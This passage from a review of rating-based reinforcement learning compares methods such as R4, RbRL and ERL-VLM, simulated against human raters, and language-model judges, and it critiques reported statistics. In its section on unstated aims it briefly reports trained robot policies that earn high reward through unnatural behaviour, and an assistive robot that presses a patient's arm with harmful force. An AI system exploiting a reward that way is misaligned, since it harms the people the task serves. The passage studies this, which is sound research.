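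Wrong preferences do more damage than the same percentage of wrong ratings, because each one reverses the order of two segments, and when 50% are wrong the preferences contain no information. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PEBBLE with randomly reversed preferences on Sweep Into, a robot-arm task. The average return fell steeply, from 850 with 10% of the preferences wrong to 217 with 20% and 37 with 40%, although the runs varied widely (the standard deviation at 10% was 934).

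The table suggests why R4 tolerates one-class errors, but not why RbRL fails. Part of the gap between them probably exists even without rating errors. With correct ratings, RbRL's final returns on this task varied about four and a half times as much as R4's, and the area under its learning curve, which sums returns over training, was less than half of R4's. A test on one task also can't show whether the gap would be as wide on others.

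### Noise on a ten-point scale

Metz and colleagues disturbed ratings from 1 to 10 by amounts that could exceed one class. The formula in their main text is

new rating = rating + N_T(0, 10β, 1, 10).

N_T is a truncated normal distribution. Its four arguments are the mean, the standard deviation, and the lowest and highest values it can produce. The parameter β sets the amount of noise. Taken literally, the formula adds at least 1 to every rating and can push ratings far above 10. The appendix has a more sensible version, which centres the distribution on the original rating and cuts it off at the ends of the scale:

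new rating ~ N_T(rating, 10β, 1, 10).

Under this version, the noise pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, because a 10 can only go down and a 1 can only go up. The averages work out as follows:

| β | Standard deviation before truncation | Average new rating for a 1 | Average new rating for a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

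At β = 0.75, the average ratings of the worst and best segments differ by only one point, so a single rating gives almost no information about a segment's quality. But better segments still get higher ratings on average, and Metz and colleagues trained the reward model on 10,000 rated segments, so it could average over many similar examples.

On both HalfCheetah and Walker, noise weakened the correlation between the learned and true rewards. The drop was larger for ratings and comparisons than for descriptive feedback, which gives a score to a cluster of similar states and actions. The effect on the trained agents is less clear. The main text calls feedback on HalfCheetah more susceptible to noise, but the appendix lists HalfCheetah among the more robust tasks. The appendix also notes that agents often did surprisingly well with much less accurate reward models. These results come from three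 runs per noise level, which is too few to determine the effect on the agents.

*ResponseRank* (2025), a later paper on learning from preferences, supports the appendix. It used the noise levels of Metz and colleagues and ran each setting five times. On HalfCheetah, ordinary preference learning scored 5,084 without noise, 4,848 at a noise level of 0.25 and 4,492 at 0.5. The decline from no noise to 0.5 is 12%, which is smaller than the standard deviation across the noise-free runs. This is only indirect evidence about ratings. In the scheme of Metz and colleagues, noise changes the returns before the program compares them, so it mostly reverses preferences between similar segments, where a mistake does little harm.

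Noise sometimes even improved the agents, especially when the feedback consisted of corrected versions of a segment. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise made the reward model rely less on pairs of segments with nearly equal quality and more on pairs that clearly differed.

### Random errors and a consistent standard

A strict rater and an error-prone rater can both disagree with a reference rater on most ratings, but they damage the learned reward in different ways. With four equally large classes, as before, a strict rater who rates everything one class lower than the reference, except what is already in the lowest class, changes 75% of the ratings. The random errors in the 80% example change only 60%, because errors that would move a rating off the scale leave it unchanged.

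The strict rater has the higher error rate, but its errors only merge the two lowest classes and never put two segments in the wrong order. The random errors reverse some pairs but leave all four classes with different average ratings.

Collecting more ratings therefore reduces only the effect of random errors. If the rater's standard is too strict, the experimenter has to add a class at the low end or show the rater better behaviour. An experimenter who knows only how often a rater disagrees with a reference can't tell which remedy to use.

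Real errors may fit neither description, because a rater can repeatedly misjudge one kind of behaviour. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise* tests seven kinds of preference error that depend on the segments. On Sweep Into, with 30% of the preferences wrong, three kinds gave higher average returns than purely random errors and four gave lower ones. The averages for the seven kinds ranged from 69 to 383, compared with 115 for random errors, and most of the standard deviations were about as large as the averages or larger. These results do not show that either sort of error is generally worse. Kharyal and colleagues warn that errors which reverse the order of the average ratings could harm R4, but their noise test contained only one-class errors.

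### R4 against RbRL with correct ratings

The main comparison between the two methods uses simulated ratings without errors. In the offline experiments, both methods trained on the same balanced ratings, so the loss was the main difference between them. The table gives the average return near the end of training, with the standard deviation. The p-values come from Kharyal and colleagues. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

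| Task | R4 | RbRL | p, final return | p, area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (offline) | −19.9 ± 3.5 | −39.1 ± 13.0 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Double pendulum (offline) | 9,212 ± 273 | 8,486 ± 1,240 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah (offline) | 3,638 ± 1,116 | 1,746 ± 1,380 | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| Walker-walk | 737 ± 173 | 77 ± 60 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Walker-stand | 594 ± 224 | 239 ± 133 | below 0.001 | 0.020 |
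| Cheetah-run | 748 ± 61 | 111 ± 210 | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 ± 198 | 438 ± 339 | 0.267 | 0.217 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 ± 86 | 467 ± 27 | 0.225 | 0.493 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 ± 157 | 5 ± 3 | below 0.001 | 0.006 |

R4 has the higher average on eight of the nine tasks, and on three of the online tasks RbRL barely learned anything. On the two Quadruped tasks the methods did about equally well.

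The paper overstates some of these results. It says that R4 either learned faster or ended higher on every offline task, with p below 0.03, but the smaller of the two p-values for Reacher is 0.040. Picking the better of two tests also makes a false positive more likely. The usual correction would require a p-value below 0.025, which the double pendulum and Half Cheetah meet but Reacher does not.

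The online experiments also included the preference-learning methods PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. With RbRL, this made four comparisons per task, so Kharyal and colleagues required p to be below 0.0125. They write that R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four tasks. The published p-values support the claim about speed only for Humanoid-stand. On Cheetah-run, for example, the p-value against PEBBLE is 0.027. The count of three tasks is correct only if R4 is compared with RbRL alone.

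The claim about final returns agrees with the published p-values, but those values are too small for five runs. On Walker-walk, R4 averaged 737 and QPA 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. A test with five independent results per method would give a p-value of about 0.4, but the published value is 0.005. The p-values for online returns fit a test with 50 results per method, perhaps ten episodes from each run, while those for the area under the curve fit a test with five. Episodes from the same trained agent tend to be alike, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. R4's lead over RbRL on Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Humanoid-stand would still be statistically significant with five results per method. On Walker-stand, the same test would give a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03.

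The online results can't show how much of R4's lead comes from its loss, because R4 also used a changing scale, collected more feedback early in training, and drew a third of its queries from the 30% of recent trajectories with the highest predicted returns. Without the feedback schedule and this way of choosing queries, R4 did about as well on two of the three tasks tested. The other methods did no better when they used the same schedule, but they otherwise kept their default settings, so RbRL presumably had a fixed scale.

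RbRL can also do much better than it did here. In the k experiments by Rose and colleagues, its agents averaged between 839 and 931 on a walker from the same collection of tasks, where Kharyal and colleagues got 77. Rose and colleagues trained the agent with a different algorithm and used 1,000 ratings.

### When measures of success disagree

Which method performs better can depend on when the experimenter measures the return. On the offline double-pendulum task, the final returns of R4 and RbRL show no clear difference, but the area under the learning curve is more than twice as large for R4. R4 is therefore the better choice for a short training run, though either method could work if only the final agent matters.

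Ranking methods by how well their reward models order trajectories can reverse the ranking given by their agents' return, as it does for PEBBLE and R4 on Cheetah-run. The table below lists the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and agent return for all five methods.

| Method | Walker-walk: coefficient | Walker-walk: return | Cheetah-run: coefficient | Cheetah-run: return | Humanoid-stand: coefficient | Humanoid-stand: return |
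|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |

On Walker-walk, all five methods rank in the same order on both measures. On Cheetah-run, R4 has the highest return but only the fourth-best coefficient. The three preference methods also rank in opposite orders on the two measures there, although their returns are close.

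Kharyal and colleagues' choice of trajectories may have contributed. They calculated the coefficient on trajectories from training. If each method's score came from its own agent's trajectories, the scores are not directly comparable. An agent that learns to run well early produces many trajectories with similar returns, which are harder to rank than a mixture of falls and sprints.

The coefficient also ignores some properties of a reward that affect learning. Muslimani and colleagues proved that it does not change under potential-based shaping, provided that the trajectories start from the same distribution of states and never end. Shaping adds

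γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ is a function that assigns a value to each state, and γ is the discount factor. Designers use shaping to speed up training, for instance by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal. Two rewards can therefore have the same coefficient while one trains a good agent much sooner than the other.

Metz and colleagues found a similar mismatch using a different measure, the correlation between learned and true rewards on held-out data. Across their tasks and feedback types, this correlation was only weakly related to the trained agent's return. Agents did poorly on the four-legged Ant even though the correlations were high, while some came close to expert performance on Humanoid, where the correlations were lower.

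The Ant result fits the theoretical argument by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, that a reward model with a low error on the data used to check it can still lead to a bad policy. This happens mainly because training moves the agent towards behaviour that the data did not cover. A few overrated actions hardly affect the average error over existing data, but an agent that maximises the predicted reward will learn to choose them.

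Measures of agreement can still help people choose between rewards. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to select reward functions for a small test problem. Access to the agreement coefficient made them 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained good agents.

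## How simulated ratings compare with ratings from people

Few researchers have compared simulated feedback with feedback from people. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) includes the review mentioned earlier, which covered 45 studies. Fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms in it had been tested with people other than their authors, and only 41% of the studies with outside participants included any non-experts. For ratings, the most detailed comparison is a small study by Kharyal and colleagues, who tested R4 and RbRL.

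### Eight people and two robots

Seven of the eight participants rated clips of the Reacher arm, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. Six of the eight gave AI, machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field. The researchers trained an agent on each task, stored its trajectories and drew clips from them at random. Each Reacher clip was a full 50-step episode. A Hopper clip lasted up to 200 steps but ended early if the robot fell, so its length alone was a strong hint about its quality.

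The instructions described the goal and roughly ranked the behaviors from best to worst. For Reacher, the best arms stayed near the target throughout, followed by arms that reached it several times, then arms that reached it once and left. The worst never came close or moved too fast. Participants chose how many classes to use, with a minimum of two, and could add a lower class if they saw a clip worse than any before. They could also replay clips and skip those they were unsure about.

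Participants went through 159 clips for Reacher and 115 for Hopper. Kharyal and colleagues drew 100 of each person's ratings at random, trained reward models on them with both methods, and trained an agent on each reward model. They repeated this five times per participant.

The participants' ratings looked quite unlike simulated ones. Participants used between 4 and 12 classes and distributed clips very unevenly among them. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, as a simulated rater does when a threshold lies between two returns. But the participants' classes overlapped, whereas those of a simulated rater that makes no errors never do, since every clip it rates 3 has a higher return than every clip it rates 2.

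With these ratings, R4 performed better than RbRL on both tasks, and it learned faster. The table gives the average final returns with their standard deviations.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.006 |

R4's lead in Reacher doesn't mean that a hundred human ratings taught the task well, because the agents were still poor. The clips that participants watched had an average true return of −13.3, and the worst had a return of −45.0. A clip and an episode have the same length in Reacher, so their returns can be compared directly. R4's agents did clearly worse than the average clip, and RbRL's agents did about as badly as the worst one.

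### The gap on Reacher

Kharyal and colleagues write that R4 did only slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones, and conclude that it is robust to the variability of human feedback. They support this with a plot for Reacher and offer no such comparison for Hopper. Their published averages for Reacher give the following picture:

| Method | Simulated ratings | Human ratings | Difference |
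|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | −19.9 | −27.7 | 7.7 |
| RbRL | −39.1 | −44.6 | 5.5 |

For R4, the difference is more than twice the standard deviation of the simulated runs and equals 40% of R4's lead over RbRL in simulation. The usual significance test gives a p-value of roughly 0.04 to 0.09, depending on how many participants' results went into the human average. The true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice the observed one, so these results don't justify calling it small.

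The conditions also differed, because the simulated offline experiment used four equally large classes with hand-picked thresholds, while the participants rated a random selection of clips on scales of their own. The gap therefore combines two effects: participants sometimes ranked clips in an order that did not match the true returns, and they divided the clips among the classes differently. Even a flawless rater with the same uneven classes would produce the second effect. Kharyal and colleagues do not say whether the simulated rater in their plot graded the participants' clips or copied their scales.

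A fairer comparison would sort one participant's 100 clips by true return. If the participant gave the lowest rating to 12 clips, the simulated rater would give it to the 12 clips with the lowest returns, and so on up the scale. Both raters would then give each rating to the same number of clips, and any remaining difference in the trained agents would come from which clips received which rating. This requires no new participants, because the published data contain both the ratings and the true returns.

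Although the conditions didn't match, the simulation correctly predicted which method would do better with human ratings. R4 with human ratings also did better than RbRL with error-free simulated ratings, so on this task the choice of method mattered more than the source of the ratings.

### The published ratings

The dataset lists the states and actions of every clip, the rating each participant gave it, and its true return. Kharyal and colleagues left the ratings on their original scales, so a 5 from someone who uses six classes doesn't mean the same thing as a 5 from someone who uses twelve.

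The number of human raters is also unclear. Kharyal and colleagues report an average of 6.22 classes per person for Reacher, but seven whole numbers cannot have that average, so it doesn't fit the stated seven people. It does fit nine. The Hopper average of 6.57 fits seven people instead of the stated six, and the published significance test for Reacher fits five results per method. The difference between R4 and RbRL is large enough that a miscount probably wouldn't reverse it, but the number of raters matters to anyone who wants to model how people vary.

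Someone building a simulated rater can use the ratings to see how wide each person's classes were and how much the classes overlapped. The ratings are less useful for measuring consistency. If a person gives the higher rating to the clip with the lower true return, only a repeat rating can show whether the person would do so again, and Kharyal and colleagues mention no repeats.

### Earlier tests of RbRL with people

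Two years before the R4 study, White and colleagues reported an experiment in which one of them rated the Cheetah running task on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each scale. Agents did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. White and colleagues thought that a long scale makes it hard to give each class a clear meaning, so the ratings become inconsistent.

That is plausible, but three runs with a single rater, who was also an author, can't establish it. The simulated rater can easily tell classes apart, yet its results on Quadruped also got worse with more classes. Some of the harm from a long scale may therefore not come from human judgement.

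The same paper describes a study with 20 participants, who used only two classes. Seven trained Cheetah, seven trained a simulated swimmer, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving preferences, in random order. Participants gave ratings faster than preferences, so fixing the time rather than the number of answers favoured ratings.

On Cheetah and the swimmer, RbRL did as well as preference learning or better. One Cheetah participant's ratings produced an agent with a final score below −10, while the other agents scored above zero and usually above 20. White and colleagues suspected that some participants had not understood the task. They then compared the best three of seven participants for each method, and RbRL was consistently ahead. But choosing the best participants after seeing the results removes the failures that a simulated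 rater never produces, because a program that grades by the true return can't misunderstand the task.

White and colleagues also called for ways to measure the inconsistency they expected from fatigue. The timing of these errors could matter, because a tired person would make more of them late in a session. If the agent is training at the same time, those late ratings cover its best behaviour. The noise tests on R4 and RbRL instead spread errors at random over all the rated trajectories.

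### A crowd compared with a scripted teacher

The largest comparison of a simulated labeller with people used preferences instead of ratings. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds of feedback, 50 people compared every pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. People could also declare a tie or say they could not tell. More than 2,000 people from 46 countries took part. The simulated labeller was the error-free scripted teacher that most preference-learning research uses.

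The table gives each agent's return as a fraction of what an agent trained on the task's own reward earned at the same stage.

| Stage | Stand: people | Stand: program | Walk: people | Walk: program | Run: people | Run: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| While feedback was arriving | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
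| After the last round | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The first row is the cleanest comparison because people and the program labelled the same pairs. People's labels gave better agents on all three tasks. The score of 1.01 for running means that the robot did as well as an agent with the true reward had done by that early point, not that it ran well. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage of people's labels to ties. Many early pairs show two clumsy failures, which people often called equal, while the program never declared a tie. B-Pref's Equal teacher, which also declares ties, had a similar advantage.

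Agents trained on people's labels did not keep their early lead. Averaged over the whole period in which feedback arrived, they did as well as agents trained on the program's labels, but after the final round the program-trained agents did better. The difference was largest for standing, where agents trained on people's labels stayed at about 0.6 of the ideal while the program-trained agents rose to 0.96.

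Metcalf and colleagues think people find it hard to guide an agent once its behaviour resembles the goal. People agreed with each other more as training went on, which suggests that this difficulty did not lead them to guess. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The standing task had the most agreement among people late in training, but the lowest overall match between their labels and the simulated rater's. People seem to have applied a shared standard that differed from the task's reward. For instance, they may accept a slight crouch as standing even if the reward keeps rising until the robot is fully upright.

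Agreement was not a good guide to which labels were useful. When Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the agents scored 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for randomly chosen pairs. Agents could also do equally well when people's labels differed from the program's. In the first round, the two matched on only 58% of the running pairs, yet running was the task with the smallest difference in return. Some of the mismatches were ties, which leave a pair unranked rather than reversing its order.

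These results describe the combined judgement of 50 people. A majority vote cancels most individual mistakes, so one person's labels would probably be much noisier. The participants in the rating studies each worked alone.

### What a sum of rewards leaves out

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) questioned whether people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards, as scripted teachers and simulated raters do. The study compared human and scripted preferences on navigation, locomotion and robot-arm tasks and found frequent disagreement on all of them. In one example, where a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, the person considered which way the robot was heading, which the script did not take into account. The human raters were the paper's authors, so unfamiliarity with the tasks probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

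Kim and colleagues then changed the reward model to fit human judgement better. In their model, the reward at each step can depend on what happened earlier in the segment, and some moments get more weight than others. With the same human labels on four locomotion datasets, the average score rose from 62 with an ordinary reward model to 84, matching agents trained on the task's own reward. On the mazes it rose from 20 to 49. If those gains are real, the labels contained much information that the simpler model had treated as noise.

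Later work weakens this evidence. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) reran the method on the same locomotion labels in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Their scores average only 70 over those four datasets and vary widely between runs. They left out the mazes because of a serious bug in the environment.

An and colleagues also compared human and scripted labels. Two of their three methods did about equally well with both, but the third did much worse with scripted ones. Kim and colleagues had found the reverse on some easy tasks, where ordinary methods did better with scripted labels. Scripted labels therefore don't always produce better results than human ones, and no fixed correction would convert a simulated score into a human one. Muslimani and Taylor, however, tested a method that performed consistently with human and simulated preferences on a simple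 task, swinging up a pole on a cart. Their method first teaches the reward model to give random behaviour a low reward.

### Mistakes and unstated aims

A person's ratings may differ from the true return because the person made a mistake or because they want something that the task's reward leaves out. Kharyal and colleagues take the different ratings for clips of similar return as a sign that people express preferences missing from the reward, but they attribute R4's lower return with human ratings to "human noise".

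What a return of −27.7 means depends on which explanation is correct. If the participants made mistakes, the agents learned Reacher less well than they could have. If the participants gave slow, controlled movement more weight than the task's reward gives it, as the instructions encouraged them to, the agents may have learned what the participants wanted and lost some true return as a result. If success is measured by the task's reward, both outcomes count as the same failure.

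*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems that use language models to write reward functions, provides evidence for both. Two of its authors watched clips of the trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmarks' own scores at 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks, but only at 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Raters can make mistakes on the last two sets because success often depends on things that are hard to see, such as the force of a contact or the speed of an ungainly walk.

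The same raters also scored how natural the behaviour looked. Nine of 67 trained humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this was not a quirk of training, the researchers scripted hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place by hand, and both earned a comparable reward. Few people who ask a robot to walk would accept either behaviour, so the reward does not capture everything they want.

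Human mistakes and aims missing from the reward can affect ratings of the same clip. One robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the task's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The reward did not penalise this force enough, and a person watching the video may not notice it.

Agreement between raters doesn't show which explanation is right. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, so an aim can be real and still vary from person to person. Raters who all watch the same camera angle can also miss the same collision. The rising agreement in Metcalf and colleagues' crowd is evidence against random guessing, but it is as consistent with raters missing the same things as with their sharing an aim.

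### Simulating each kind of departure

A simulated rater could include both kinds if it applied its thresholds to a score such as

score = R + λA + e,

where R is the true return, A measures some other quality such as smoothness, λ is the weight the rater gives it, and e is a random error. The usual simulated rater sets λ and e to zero, and noise tests change only the errors.

Whether a simulated rater has a consistent bias or makes random errors matters most when there are many ratings. Suppose a jerky clip has a return of 30, a smooth one has a return of 25, and a clip needs 32 to be rated good. A rater who adds 10 points for smoothness and makes no errors always calls the smooth clip good and the jerky one bad. A rater who ignores smoothness but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points calls the jerky clip good 42% of the time and the smooth one good 24% of the time.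 If each rater rates each clip once, the two agree on both clips about one time in seven.

More ratings of similar clips average out a rater's random errors, but if a rater prefers smoothness, they only make that preference clearer. A simulation that treats every difference between a person's ratings and the task's reward as random error therefore predicts that more feedback will move the agent towards that reward. This prediction is wrong if the rater has another aim.

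When a simulated rater has an added aim, the experimenter should report both the true return and the rater's own score, R + λA, because an agent that satisfies the rater may lose some true return. The closest equivalent with human raters is to show them the trained agents. Kim and colleagues did this with pairs of agents trained on different reward models, although the judges were again the authors.

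Experiments with people could help researchers decide which kind of departure to simulate. If a participant rates the same clips twice without recognising them, the differences between the two sets of ratings give an estimate of random error. To find mistakes that a participant would repeat, the experimenter could show the hidden quantity in the video, such as the contact force, and collect the ratings again. If a rating changes, the participant probably misjudged what happened the first time. If it stays the same, the participant may be judging by something that the task's reward omits.

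## Ratings from AI models where no true reward exists

An experimenter who has neither a reward function nor human raters can ask an AI model for the ratings. Without a reward function, the experimenter can't compute returns and set thresholds to divide them into rating classes, so the rating standard depends on the model and the wording of its instructions. The experimenter can change either one, but can't tell from the prompt how good behaviour must be to earn a "good" rating.

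### A vision-language model as the rater

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced ERL-VLM, a version of RbRL that gets its ratings from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Their rater was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested the method on three simulated robot-arm tasks (sweeping a puck into a hole, opening a drawer and getting a ball into a goal), on 20 simulated kitchen tasks and on a real robot arm. On the simulated robot-arm tasks, the loop has four steps:

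1. After every 5,000 training steps, the program draws 50 images at random from the agent's past behaviour. It removes the robot from each image so that the object is easy to see.
2. A first prompt names the task and asks Gemini to analyse the image with regard to completing it.
3. A second prompt returns this analysis to Gemini and asks for a rating, for example "bad", "average" or "good".
4. The program refits the reward model to all the ratings and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience.

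For the kitchen tasks, Gemini gets a sequence of images with the actions between them, and rates each action. The kitchen prompt defines "good" as completing the task and "average" as partial completion or a critical step towards the goal. The robot-arm prompt doesn't define the classes, so how far a drawer must be open to count as "good" depends on Gemini.

As with simulated ratings, the lowest class receives ratings before the others. ERL-VLM rescales the predicted returns and places the learner boundaries separately for each training batch, but it has no basis for placing them when a batch contains only one class. Luu and colleagues therefore include all the classes in every batch and give rare classes more weight in the loss.

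To limit the damage from wrong ratings, they replace RbRL's cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error. This adds up the differences between the predicted class probabilities and the target, which is 1 for the class that Gemini chose and 0 for the others. The sum simplifies to

L = 2(1 − Q),

where Q is the probability that the reward model gave to Gemini's rating. The cross-entropy is −ln Q. Comparing the slopes of the two losses shows that the new one multiplies the push from each rating by 2Q. A rating that the reward model finds implausible therefore counts for less. This helps when the rating is wrong, but it also slows learning from a correct rating that the reward model does not yet expect.

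The strength of this protection depends on the confidence index k. The published formula leaves k out, which is the same as setting it to 1. With three equally wide classes, Q then always lies between 0.22 and 0.43, so the least plausible rating still has at least half the weight of the most plausible one. With k = 30, the least plausible rating could have almost no weight.

### Ratings against preferences from the same model

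Luu and colleagues compared ERL-VLM with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that shows the model two images and asks which is closer to the goal. Both methods used Gemini 1.5 Pro and the same number of queries, 10,000 for each robot-arm task and 1,500 for all the kitchen tasks combined. ERL-VLM had the highest success rate on six of the seven tasks (three robot-arm tasks and four types of kitchen task). RL-VLM-F did about as well as ERL-VLM at opening the drawer, but much worse on the other two robot-arm tasks, and it learned almost nothing on the kitchen tasks.

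The kitchen comparison may be weak evidence about ratings themselves. RL-VLM-F had only 75 preferences per task, each covering two whole sequences. One reply to the rating prompt contains a separate grade for every action in a sequence. If each reply counts as one query, ERL-VLM received many more labels for the same budget.

The robot-arm comparison is also open to doubt. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran RL-VLM-F on the same three tasks, and it succeeded in every test episode. They tested only the best saved copy from each of three runs, which overstates how well a method performs if its performance fluctuates. But Luu and colleagues report that they could not reproduce RL-VLM-F's earlier results on the ball task, so part of ERL-VLM's lead on that task may come from a weak baseline.

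The choice of model matters for either kind of feedback. On 100 test comparisons for each of these three tasks, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the better image 84–87% of the time. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

### Repeated errors and the wording of the scale

The robot-arm tasks have a built-in test of success, which allows a partial check of the ratings. Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate images from expert runs ten times and counted how often "good" and "bad" matched success and failure, leaving out "average". Accuracy was 90% for the puck, 65% for the drawer and 67% for the ball. Ratings of the same image sometimes differed even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

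Luu and colleagues concluded that the inconsistencies are minor because accuracy varied by only about four percentage points between repetitions. Stable accuracy alone doesn't show this, since a rater who misjudged a different third of the images each time would also score about 67% every time. The stable ratings they observed along the expert runs are better evidence. They also suggest that many of the errors recur, as they would if Gemini and the benchmark used different criteria for an open drawer. The new loss gives little protection against a recurring error, because the reward model learns to predict it.

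The number of rating classes also changed the standard Gemini applied. With three classes, the drawer ratings mostly rose as the drawer opened, but with two or four, Gemini sometimes gave a fully successful image one of the lowest ratings. Agents learned the drawer task best with three classes and the puck task best with two, and four classes made both worse. When the experimenter adds a class, a program that sorts returns into classes moves its thresholds by a known amount, but a language model may change how it uses the whole scale.

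### Five judges with one rubric

Language models also rate the text that other language models write, as the judge did in the experiment by Yue and Vance. Such a judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with each of five judges, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with its own grading criteria. GPT-4o-mini graded the test, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, regraded most of the answers as a check.

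| Judge during training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |

The gap between the best and worst judge, 0.043, is slightly larger than the gain from training with the worst one. The gap does not depend on the grader, since it is about the same size when GLM-5.3-Flash does the grading. But GPT-4o-mini ties for first place as a judge only when it also grades the model trained with it. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

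The evidence from science questions is weaker. Accuracy after training ranged from 0.345 to 0.406 across the five judges. When Liu and colleagues retested one trained model per judge with the answer options in ten different orders, the range narrowed to 0.361–0.384.

Judges with the same rubric differ in strictness. In further runs, Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model and set aside the answers on which the two disagreed strongly, about a quarter of the 25,600. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of those answers. One rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. An answer that argued the opposite got 4.99 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from DeepSeek.

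### Scores and order

A difference in strictness between judges need not affect what the trained model learns. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to each question (eight in their case) and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. Suppose one judge rates four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. After the subtraction, both sets become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so both judges train the model in the same way. A judge three points stricter than the first gives 1, 1, 1 and 2, because the scale does not go below 1. The best answer still gets the highest rating, but the ratings no longer distinguish the other three.

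The gap in the table must therefore come from something other than a constant offset. The judges may have ranked the answers differently, spaced their ratings differently or bunched them at one end of the scale. Training on ratings from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced models that GPT-4o-mini scored almost equally, as expected if the two judges differed mainly by an offset, but the direct evidence of that offset comes from a later DeepSeek version.

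Other training methods are more exposed to strictness:

| How training uses the rating | Effect of a uniformly stricter judge |
|---|---|
| Relative to other answers to the same question | None, until ratings pile up at the bottom of the scale |
| Only the order of the classes, with one judge | Some classes merge, but no pair changes order |
| As a number that the reward model has to predict | All predicted rewards fall, which can teach an agent to end episodes early |
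| As a pass or fail | Fewer answers pass, and possibly none |
| Pooled with ratings from another judge | Some better behaviour ranks below worse behaviour |

A judge that orders the answers differently disturbs all five, because it rewards different behaviour.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna graded the same medical answers from eleven models against criteria written by physicians. The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.84, but the untrained model scored 54.1 with DeepSeek and 33.7 with GPT-5.6-luna. A third judge, Doubao-lite, gave it 78.0. A developer who required a score of 50 would accept the model using DeepSeek or Doubao-lite but reject it using GPT-5.6-luna.

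All three judges scored the model lower on these criteria after training on a standard rubric reward, but the drop was 28 points with DeepSeek, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with Doubao-lite. Judges can thus agree on which of two models is better and still give very different estimates of the harm. Even with a correlation of 0.84, they can also rank similar models in opposite orders. DeepSeek gave 36.8 to one variant of the reward and 34.9 to another, while GPT-5.6-luna gave them 20.3 and 22.4.

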